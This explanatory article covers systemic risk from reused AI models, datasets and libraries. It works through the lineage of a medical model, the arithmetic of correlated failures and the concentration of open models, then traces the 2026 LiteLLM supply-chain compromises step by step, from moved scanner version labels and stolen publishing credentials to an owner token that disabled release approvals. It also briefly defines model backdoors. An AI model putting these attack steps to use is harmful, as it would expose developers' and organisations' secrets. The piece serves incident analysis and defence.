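# Systemic risk from reused models, datasets and libraries in AI

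## What makes a flaw in a shared component a systemic risk?

Developers assemble most AI systems from parts that other people made: pretrained models, public datasets, software libraries and the online platforms that distribute them. Reuse saves work and lets each organisation specialise, but one mistake or act of sabotage in a popular part can affect hundreds of systems with unconnected owners. Economists use the term systemic risk for the danger that trouble will strike a large part of a system instead of a single member, and the idea also applies to AI systems that share parts. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a separate legal meaning.

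### From web text to the clinic

A medical language model that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL released in 2026 shows how reused components form a chain, which here begins with text from the web. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research programme, trained Apertus, a base model, meaning a pretrained model released for others to adapt. According to the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how much developers disclose about their models, the training data for Apertus included versions of FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and FineWeb-Edu, which are public collections of web text.

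*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, which is fine-tuning Apertus, or training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. The dataset holds about 534,000 examples drawn from clinical guidelines, seven public sets of medical questions, and short patient cases modelled on ones that clinicians wrote. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, wrote many of the questions and all of the answers. The last step would be to build the fine-tuned model into an application, such as a chat program that a doctor consults. EPFL reports that the team is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to study how doctors use AI with real patients.

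Hugging Face is a model hub, a platform from which people download models and datasets. It hosts the web text, Apertus, the medical dataset and the finished model, so a fault there could affect every link in the chain. Training and running a model both require software libraries. The page for the finished model, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO*, gives a one-line command for Docker Model Runner, a tool that fetches the model from the hub and runs it. Tools of this kind need other packages, which need further packages. A transitive dependency is a component that a system uses only because another of its components needs it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traced a reference set of 48 AI software projects to 11,508 transitive packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, far more than any hospital could inspect.

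An upstream component is a model, dataset, library or service that other people build on. A downstream system is a model, application or organisation that uses one, directly or through others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) also applies these terms to organisations and notes that they are relative, since Apertus is downstream of FineWeb and upstream of the medical model. An upstream organisation affects every organisation downstream of it, including those several steps away that it has never dealt with. Often neither end can see the dependence. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that parties in the chain influence one another's systems without necessarily being able to see or control what the others do. EPFL's model is unusual in having a nearly complete lineage, the record of which models and datasets went into it.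 Many medical models are released without any training data.

A flaw in the chain may be an honest mistake, such as wrong medical advice in a dataset, which does harm without any attacker. One clinician checked 60 items from an early version of the medical dataset and rejected 16.7% of them, and the team then changed its process to prevent the errors the clinician had found. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker could use, such as a file format that allows a model file to run arbitrary code when someone loads it. A compromise is deliberate tampering with a component or with the accounts and machines that produce it, as happened to LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call language models. Tampering with a model can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

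Defenders usually have more time to respond to a vulnerability than to a compromise. A vulnerability can exist in thousands of systems for years without causing harm, and the people who discover it can often prepare a fix before they announce it. In a compromise, an attacker has already tampered with the component, and harm can begin as soon as someone installs the altered version.

### Isolated failures, shared exposure and cascades

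If a hospital connects its copy of the medical model to the wrong patient database, the failure is isolated. The cause is in that hospital's own set-up, so other hospitals are not affected.

Shared exposure means many systems are vulnerable to the same flaw because they contain the same component. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models from the Apertus, OLMo, EuroLLM and Gemma families on their medical dataset. If a false answer from gpt-oss-120b got into the dataset despite their checks, all six models trained on it, even though the four families come from different developers.

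In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the reuse of a small sentiment classification model that a security scanner had flagged because its file could run arbitrary code when loaded. They found 449 code repositories that referenced the model, 24 models that other people had fine-tuned from it, and 82 Hugging Face applications that used it. These figures are an upper limit on the harm, because only some of the 24 fine-tuned models kept the unsafe file format, and a flagged model poses little practical risk to a project that never loads it.

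A cascade is a failure that spreads in steps, with each victim giving access to the next. Suppose a tampered library copies the passwords of every developer who installs it, and one of those developers maintains a second library. The attacker uses the stolen password to publish a tampered version of the second library, which then copies its users' passwords. The cascade can therefore affect systems that never contained the first library. But each step takes time, so a maintainer who cancels stolen passwords quickly can protect everyone further along. Shared exposure can't be interrupted this way because the flaw is in every copy before anyone discovers it.

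Economists who study banks make nearly the same distinction. de Bandt and Hartmann, in *Systemic risk*, treat contagion between institutions as central but include cases in which a common shock puts many institutions in trouble at once. Hałaj and Hipp (2024), in *Decomposing systemic risk*, separated the two statistically for Canada's six largest banks, attributing changes in the banks' capital to shocks that hit a single bank, shocks that hit all of them through similar investments, and shocks that passed from bank to bank. Contagion was highest around the 2008 financial crisis. After the Basel III international capital rules came in, common exposure became relatively more important, and Hałaj and Hipp suggest that the rules may have made the banks' holdings more alike.

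The patterns also reinforce each other. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) describes two banks with similar investments, one of which owes money to the other. A fall in the market weakens both. The debtor then sells assets in a hurry, which pushes prices down further, and defaults on a creditor that is already close to insolvency. The banks might have survived any one of these effects alone. A comparable sequence in AI would start with a vulnerability in a common library that lets an attacker into many organisations at once, including some that publish their own components.

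The parallel between banks and AI has limits. A bank that lends to another can lose no more than it is owed, whereas a fault in a library does not weaken as the library is copied. Bank supervisors also have better data on how institutions are connected. Hałaj and Hipp used quarterly supervisory records of what the banks owed one another, while Cen and colleagues had to reconstruct the links between AI organisations from news articles, press releases and company blogs, which omit private deals.

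### The arithmetic of joint failure

A simple model shows why shared parts matter even when each system is fairly safe. Suppose N systems each fail in a given year with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation r. When r = 0, one system's failure does not change the probability that any other system fails, and when r = 1, they all fail or all survive. The expected number of failures is Np for any r, but the spread around it depends heavily on r.

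To find the spread, let a variable for each system equal 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each variable has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance rp(1 − p). The variance of the total adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)p(1 − p)r = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives the first of these two forms and mentions failing storage computers and defaulting borrowers among its uses. The table applies it to 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of failure. The last column gives the chance that a second system fails once a first has failed, which is p + (1 − p)r.

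| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance that a second system fails, given one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 100% |

Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, between 4 and 16 systems fail in nearly every year. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that no systems fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. Even small correlations have a large effect because 1,000 systems form 499,500 pairs, and the correlation in each pair adds to the variance. A correlation of only 0.001 doubles the variance in the number of failures.

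Adding more systems does not average out correlated failures. If each of N systems fails with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation r, the variance of the share that fails is p(1 − p)r + p(1 − p)(1 − r)/N, a result that *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) derives for loans. Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so at p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation of the share stays above 3 percentage points however many systems there are.

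Each system has a 1% chance of failing in every row of the table, so owners who look only at their own system's chance of failure would see no difference between the rows. Correlation is a property of pairs, so neither a perfect audit of one system nor a complete record of its past incidents would reveal it. Owners may even raise the risk of joint failure by making their own systems safer. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed with model banks that each bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying, but that if many diversify in similar ways, the chance of several failing together can rise. Similarly, if a thousand organisations each replace a home-made tool with the same well-maintained library, every p falls but r rises. It is disputed whether more variety would make everyone safer on balance.

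A thousand failures in one year usually do more damage than ten failures a year for a century, because help is scarce. If the available specialists can restore 20 systems a day, ten independent failures in a year cause about ten system-days of downtime. If all 1,000 systems fail together, the last ones wait 50 days and the total downtime is 25,500 system-days. Multiplied by the 1% chance of that happening, the expected downtime is 255 system-days a year, about 25 times as much, even though each system's chance of failing, p, is the same.

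A flaw in a shared component also leaves users with fewer substitutes. A clinic whose software fails can normally switch suppliers, but switching doesn't help if the new supplier built on the same faulty model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the few general-purpose models behind applications in healthcare, finance and education as single points of failure. It adds that models from separate developers may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways.

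Jackson and Pernoud give a financial example of the extra loss. One bank owes another 1 unit, and the debtor's investments fall in value from 1.5 to 0.5, so it can repay only half the debt. Together the two banks lose 1 unit, the same amount that the investments lost. If bankruptcy proceedings use up the remaining 0.5, the creditor recovers nothing and the joint loss rises to 1.5.

### What the formula leaves out

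The values of p and r do not determine how bad the worst year can be. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, for example, a flaw in a universal component might bring down all 1,000 systems about once in a thousand years, while about nine systems fail independently in each of the other years. Alternatively, about 109 systems might fail in roughly one year in eleven, with no failures in the rest. Both cases have the same p and r, and the same standard deviation of 32, but a total collapse is a real possibility only in the first. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) makes the same point about loans: p and the correlation describe the ordinary range of outcomes well, but the extreme outcomes depend on the full distribution of the common risk.

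The formula also treats all systems and all pairs alike. In practice, failures would cluster among the users of a particular library or base model, and a failure in a system that suggests drug doses does more harm than one in a system that suggests films. The formula ignores the order of events, so a cascade and a shared flaw can produce the same r even though they call for different responses. It also takes p as given, although an attacker chooses targets and has more reason to attack a component that many people use.

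Finally, r is hard to estimate from experience. Someone who watched the 1,000 perfectly correlated systems for 50 years would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

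## How much do AI systems have in common?

Owners of AI systems cannot learn how closely their systems' failures are linked by waiting for them to fail, so researchers have mostly counted the parts that the systems share. Reuse of open-source software and open models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves public records. Reuse of training data is much less well documented, and no public register lists the products that depend on closed models.

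### Software

Carmine Cesarano and Martin Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm selected 48 open-source projects for *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, published in April 2026. They started with the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as managing training runs, storing searchable data and cataloguing models, and used a language model to suggest projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed that someone used it in production, and they checked that every job had at least one project.

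A software project normally has a manifest, a file that lists the packages it needs. The manifests of the 48 projects listed 4,664 packages. Package managers, the programs that install software, then added the packages that those depend on, bringing the total to 11,508. Of the roughly 392 million lines of code, 82.6 million belong to the 48 projects themselves and the rest to the packages, so an operator who chooses these projects also gets nearly four lines of package code for each line of project code.

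These figures show how much code an operator has to trust. They are too low in some respects, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the deeper dependencies of components written in C and C++, or count things that a running system needs but no manifest lists, such as graphics drivers. They are probably too high for a typical organisation, since few would run all 48 projects. The amount of code is also a weak guide to risk, because code that never runs is little use to an attacker, and a small neglected package may be riskier than a large one with many maintainers.

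A single reference set cannot show how many real systems contain the same package. Researchers would need package lists from many working systems to estimate that. The set does suggest that systems may overlap in general infrastructure, such as the software that packages programs into containers and collects their logs. This infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the set's 82.6 million lines and most of its transitive packages. Two hospitals, for example, could use unrelated medical models and still share much of their code.

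### Open models

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag naming the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 147 members over five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

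In February 2026, most new models made from prominent language models were based on one developer's work. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted their derivatives, meaning models that other people made from them. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only converted to run on their own computers. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

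Qwen looks much smaller in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which covers models of every kind, including those for images and speech. The paper uses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts at most one download per user per day. Among models released in the last year of that period, Qwen's own account received 4.6% of downloads. The leading account, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. When such a group uploads a copy of a Qwen model, downloads of that copy count towards the group's total, not Qwen's. Systems that use repackaged models therefore depend on the repackager as well as the original developer, and a mistake in a repackager's conversion process could affect models from many developers.

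Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives a running total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. According to *TensorDex* (2026), about 710,000 repositories on the hub had information about their model family in March 2026, so Qwen's derivatives made up at most about a fifth of them.

| What the figure covers | Period | Qwen's share | Source |
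|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of about 1,500 tracked language models | February 2026 | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of language models from nine leading developers | February 2026 | 68% | Calculated from Lambert and Brand |
| Repositories that declare a model family | March to August 2026 | at most 21% | Calculated from Constellation Research and *TensorDex* |
| Downloads of newly released models of all kinds | August 2024 to August 2025 | 4.6% | Longpre and colleagues |

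The shares differ mainly because they cover different things. The first row best shows what developers of language models are building on today, while the last row is closer to what people download from the hub for any purpose. No row gives the share of working products that contain Qwen.

A model family can contain many base models. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table, lists 134,553 derivatives of 271 Qwen base models, about 500 each. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, has 38,823 derivatives of only 17 base models, about 2,300 each. An attacker who tampered with one base model would therefore expose more derivatives on average if the model came from Black Forest Labs, even though Qwen has more derivatives in total. But Qwen's base models may share training data, and a flaw in that data could affect many of them.

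About 70% of the Qwen derivatives in the table are adapters, small files of extra weights that work only when loaded together with the base Qwen model or a copy of it.

Longpre and colleagues found that the concentration of downloads fell after late 2022 and started to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt image generators. Over the whole period, 2,875 of the hub's 1.88 million models received 49.6% of all downloads.

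### What lineage tags leave out

Most models on the hub have no tag naming a base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found such a tag on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. *TensorDex* examined 2.75 million repositories a little later and found no family information for 74.2% of them. Some of these models have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch, but the tags don't distinguish them from derivatives whose developers left the field blank.

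Family information is missing from 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth of models and from more than 88% of the least-downloaded two-fifths, so tag counts describe popular models better than obscure ones. Some tags are also wrong, because people copy another repository's description or edit it in ways that hide the true parent. If the software for adapting well-known models fills in the tag automatically, the counts will overstate the share of those models.

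Researchers' counting rules can also make AI systems seem to have more in common than they do. Some developers merge several models into one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) credits each merged model to its most-downloaded parent. This avoids counting a model more than once, which is sensible for comparing kinds of reuse, but it favours popular families and hides the other parents from anyone tracing a flaw. Laufer and colleagues warn of the opposite error. Developers often release several sizes of a model as separate base models, which the family trees then treat as unrelated.

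Even for one model family, counts of derivatives can differ by a factor of two. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* noted that Hugging Face had counted about half as many. Different definitions of a derivative may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives more than 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base by mid-2025, but more than 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag.

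### Datasets and closed models

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the best-known example of a shared data source. The FineWeb collections used to train Apertus, a Swiss language model, come from it, as do the image links in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. The two models therefore share a data source, but a chart of which models were built from which would not show it.

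The hub's records cannot show how common such overlaps are. Only 7.1% of the models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* declare a training dataset, so two developers who trained on the same web text may have no entry in common. Laufer and colleagues found that the most frequent entry was "imagefolder", a general tool for loading a folder of pictures, which two developers with entirely different pictures can both list. Disclosure is also getting worse. Longpre and colleagues report that the share of downloads going to models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

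Customers of a closed model send requests to the provider's servers and never receive the weights. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. These percentages suggest heavy reliance on the companies that sell closed models, but they do not show how many products use each model. A count would also have to include products that use a model through another company's software, under deals that may be private.

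When customers use a model through an interface, the provider can change the model for all of them at once, whether or not they want the change. A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it, which protects against bad updates but also delays good ones.

### Why developers choose the same parts

Developers reuse models because it costs less than training their own. Suppose pretraining a model costs F and adapting it costs a. An organisation that trains its own model pays F, but if n organisations share one, each pays only F/n + a. If the model's developer gives it away, each pays only a. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this saving in computing power and engineering time as the main attraction of pretrained models.

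Reuse would save just as much if it were spread over fifty base models, so other factors must draw developers to the same few. One is compatibility, because a popular model attracts adapters, repackaged copies and supporting tools that make it more useful to the next developer. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them built on Qwen. Another factor is size, because a model has to fit on the hardware people own. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a range in which Qwen offers many choices.

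Benchmarks lead many developers to choose the same models at around the same time. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, since people who consult the same rankings tend to pick the model at the top. Once enough people use a model, it becomes the default in tutorials and tools, and later developers may use it without comparing it with others. Hugging Face recorded roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, and concluded from this steady pace that Qwen had become part of developers' default workflow.

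Defaults can also change quickly. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, before Llama and then Qwen took the lead. Because older derivatives can remain in use, the systems now running are probably more varied than the newest ones. Some projects could also switch models if they had to. Yasmin and colleagues studied 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models and found that 52.6% used more than one. In those projects, 37% of the models were interchangeable. But most projects had adapted their models and would often have to adapt a replacement too.

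### Popularity and importance

Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning. It had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total, though other models get more attention. People can use a search function built on a model like this without having heard of the model.

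Download counts can also overstate or understate how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues note that the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Lambert and Brand note that a company may download a model once, store its own copy and serve it to many customers.

For software, the number of direct users can be just as misleading. Suppose only three projects use a small date-reading package directly, but the three are a popular training framework, a program that runs models and the tool that fetches files from the hub. The package would rank near the bottom by direct users but be present in a large share of AI systems. To discover how widely it is used, someone would have to trace every system's dependencies down to the lowest level. That requires complete records, which are often missing for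 pretrained models. Only 21.2% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied documented their models anywhere outside the code.

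## How did one compromised library reach thousands of organisations?

In 2026 attackers twice published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a free library that applications use to call language models. In March they got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, and in October through a key that the developers had accidentally made public in May. Many people who received the tampered versions had never chosen LiteLLM, because other software installed it for them.

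### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

Language model providers often use their own request formats, so a developer who switches providers may have to rewrite part of an application. With LiteLLM, the application sends every request in OpenAI's format, and the library translates it for any of more than 100 model services. Developers can build LiteLLM into a program or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests for a whole organisation and tracks each team's spending.

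Each provider gives its customers an API key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. A gateway needs the keys for every provider the organisation uses. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's gateway stores them together in a database, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway's server can obtain them all. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* argues that this makes gateway libraries unusually valuable targets. The computers that run these libraries often hold other secrets, such as passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

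### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March compromise began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the hacking group TeamPCP took over an account that Trivy's developers used for automated work. On 19 March 2026 the group used the account to publish a tampered version of Trivy. It also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy automatically for projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub.

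A version label on GitHub names one particular state of the code, but anyone with enough access can move the label to different code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the attackers moved existing trivy-action labels to their own release. A project that referred to trivy-action by one of those labels would then run the tampered scanner at its next check, even though nobody at the project had changed anything.

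LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system, a series of automated steps that test, scan and publish new code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company that maintains the library, also called LiteLLM, blame three features of this system. The developers had not fixed the exact version of Trivy to use, a practice called pinning. Every step ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read information meant for the publishing step. That information included long-lived credentials for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python users install libraries.

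The attack needed all three weaknesses. If the developers had pinned Trivy to an exact copy of the code, the tampered scanner would not have run. If they had run it in a separate environment, it would have found no publishing credentials. If the credentials had expired within minutes, they would probably have been useless by the time the attackers tried them.

On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing the build system. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so an organisation that inspected only it would have found nothing wrong. Users trusted PyPI to give them what LiteLLM's developers had written, but PyPI accepted the files because the attackers had valid credentials.

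The two versions contained malware that searched a computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started, so it could steal passwords and keys even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM believes the attack on it was linked to Trivy, but was still investigating when it published its *Security Update* (2026). Other evidence supports the link. BoostSecurity reports that researcher Rami McCarthy also connected LiteLLM's build system to the attack on Trivy, and Snyk found that the tampered Trivy release carried the same kind of password-stealing code.

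### Systems that never chose LiteLLM

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the compromise on the day it happened. According to *anatomy of a supply chain attack litellm on pypi*, he was testing a plugin for Cursor, a code editor, and his computer fetched LiteLLM automatically because the plugin needed it.

McMahon's computer then ran out of memory. Snyk attributes this to a mistake in the malware that made it keep starting new copies of itself. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, and the news spread across developer forums within an hour. Without the mistake, the attackers might have kept collecting passwords for much longer, because copying a password does not usually slow a computer down.

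LiteLLM was a transitive dependency for McMahon. Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, names nine packages that depend directly on LiteLLM in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. They include CrewAI and Browser-Use, which developers use to build AI agents, and Comet's own product, Opik. SOCRadar, a security company, names others, such as MLflow, which developers use to track their models.

Suppose an agent framework requires LiteLLM "version 1.60 or later". A package manager normally installs the newest version that fits. Someone who installed the framework at 10:30 UTC on 24 March would have received a clean copy of LiteLLM, while someone who installed it half an hour later would have received a tampered one. Neither the framework's developers nor its users would have done anything differently in the two cases.

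A system that depended on LiteLLM was exposed only if it installed or updated the library while a tampered version was available, and only if nothing restricted it to an older version. People who already had version 1.82.6 and did not update were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the packages it needs, were also safe because its developers had fixed the versions of those packages.

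In a similar attack in May 2026, attackers published a tampered version of the French AI developer Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM avoided this attack because, according to the company, its library contacts Mistral's service directly and does not use the package.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Attackers can use the passwords they collect from one organisation to reach others. Mercor, which recruits people to write and check training data for AI developers, confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compete with one another and train their models separately, but all three were Mercor customers.

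An intruder at Mercor might have been able to reach information that these customers had shared with it, whether or not they used LiteLLM themselves. Pinning their own packages would not have protected them, because the tampered software ran on Mercor's systems. They could only limit what they gave Mercor or ask how it managed its software. The breach does not show that attackers entered the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

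LiteLLM relied on Trivy to scan its code, Mercor relied on LiteLLM, and AI developers relied on Mercor to handle their work. Those developers might have known that they depended on Mercor, but they would have had little reason to ask which scanner LiteLLM's maintainers used.

### How many organisations did the March attack affect?

Published accounts differ on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available from 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the packages, blocking installation, about 40 minutes later. Other reports put the window at two to three hours. LiteLLM also warned everyone who had installed or updated the library before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the tampered versions became available.

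The longest period runs until the packages were deleted, which Dholakia and Jaff say was complete by 16:00. That period makes sense for a warning, because some companies keep their own copies of packages and can keep installing a bad version after PyPI blocks it. But 40 minutes is the best figure for how long PyPI itself offered the tampered versions. The reports of two to three hours match neither the quarantine nor the deletion.

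LiteLLM had about 3.4 million downloads a day at the time. If people downloaded it at a constant rate, the number of downloads in 40 minutes would be:

3,400,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 94,000

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Comet's figure of 95 million downloads a month gives a similar result, about 88,000. The choice of window matters much more:

| Window | Length | Downloads at 3.4 million a day |
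|---|---|---|
| Until the quarantine | 40 minutes | about 94,000 |
| Given in some reports | 2 to 3 hours | about 283,000 to 425,000 |
| LiteLLM's warning period | 5 hours 21 minutes | about 758,000 |

None of these figures is a count of victims. The daily total covers every version of LiteLLM, including older ones that projects had pinned, but only the two newest were tampered with. Automated tests inflate the count, as they do for models, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. Some copies end up on computers that hold no useful passwords. Downloads also vary through the day, and the window opened at 3:39 a.m. in California.

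Download counts can also understate how widely a package is used, because a company may install one stored download on hundreds of computers, and a developer may build the package into a Docker image that many other people run.

The October attack provides a rough check on the method. PyPI offered that tampered version for 104 minutes, which would mean about 246,000 downloads at a rate of 3.4 million a day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000, a fifth as many. The March estimate is not necessarily wrong by the same factor, since LiteLLM's popularity and its users' habits may have changed in seven months. But an average daily rate can exaggerate how many people receive a particular version.

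SOCRadar describes an analysis, published in August 2026, of more than 2,500 exposed organisations and about 434,000 files captured from build pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, and the average is about 174 per organisation.

SOCRadar also found that 95% of the 2,500 organisations appeared in the data before the tampered versions of LiteLLM came out. About 2,375 therefore first appeared during the Trivy stage, and about 125 afterwards. LiteLLM may have reached more than 125 organisations, because some of the earlier victims may also have installed it, and data from build pipelines would miss many developers who installed it on their own laptops.

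"Thousands of organisations" reasonably describes exposure to the whole campaign. Most of that exposure came through Trivy, and LiteLLM's share is unknown. The August figures measure only exposure, so they do not confirm that the attackers stole a working password from each organisation, or used one.

### The October compromise

LiteLLM's developers had rebuilt their release process by the end of March, but in October an attacker published another tampered version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company put a settings file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents write code and propose changes to LiteLLM's projects.

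The developers soon noticed the mistake. They overwrote the change that contained the file and listed the keys to revoke, or disable, but nobody revoked the master key. Anyone who had already copied it could still use it, and on 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used it to enter the agent platform.

The developers had given the platform a GitHub token, a stored credential that lets a program act for a user, so that its agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers, so the attacker gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm sensitive actions with a second proof of identity, but it did not do so when this kind of token was used.

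Over the following days, the attacker used LiteLLM's automated workflows to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. Wang reports that the attacker was looking mainly for keys to AI providers.

The attacker next targeted the repository that controlled releases, proposing a change that would make it fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. Few people could approve changes, and the attacker could not get this one approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

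Each release normally also needed approval from a special account that worked only on a particular device in LiteLLM's office. The developers had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it.

A rule that requires two people's approval works only if an attacker can't get both people's tokens. Here the attacker had taken both from the same set of workflows, and so could give both approvals. Keeping the old rule might not have stopped the attack either because, as Wang points out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it.

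The tampered version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23. The company needed longer to wake the people who could remove the Docker images, which remained available until 14:20. In October the release process also put the tampered code into the official image, whose users had been safe in March. Customers who used LiteLLM's separate registry for businesses were not affected.

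Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted 49,000 downloads and found that the attacker was trying out stolen passwords within about four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker was checking which AI models the victims' Amazon cloud accounts could use. Criminals can run models on such accounts and leave the owners to pay. At least some of the downloads therefore led to theft, though no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

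### Why the March changes did not prevent it

In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes a new release process that addressed the weaknesses the March attack had revealed. LiteLLM moved its security scans into their own environment and the steps that published releases into a separate repository. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI checks that an upload comes from a particular GitHub workflow and gives that workflow a short-lived credential. The developers no longer had to store a long-lived credential that a compromised scanner could steal.

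These changes would probably have stopped a repeat of the March attack, in which the attackers published from outside the build system. In October the attacker controlled the build system, so the upload came from LiteLLM's official workflow and passed PyPI's check of its origin.

The new process still made the attack harder. The attacker had to switch off the release repository's strict approval rules, which left conspicuous entries in GitHub's logs. But those entries did not lead anyone to stop the attack in time, because LiteLLM learned of it only after the tampered version had been public for more than an hour.

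The most important failures lay outside the release process. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route. If the agent platform's token could only have proposed changes, the attacker could not have used it to switch off the restrictions on the release repository. The March review had concentrated on how LiteLLM published its code, but the platform, an internal experiment, gave access to the same GitHub organisation.

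### What a valid signature proves

LiteLLM started signing its Docker images after the March attack. To sign a file, a program computes a short fingerprint of its contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that the file has not changed since.

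Dholakia and Jaff proposed signing to counter three attacks: using stolen credentials to publish a release, altering a file already on a download site, and moving a version label to a different file. An attacker without the signing key could still do any of these, but the file would have no valid signature, and users who checked would notice.

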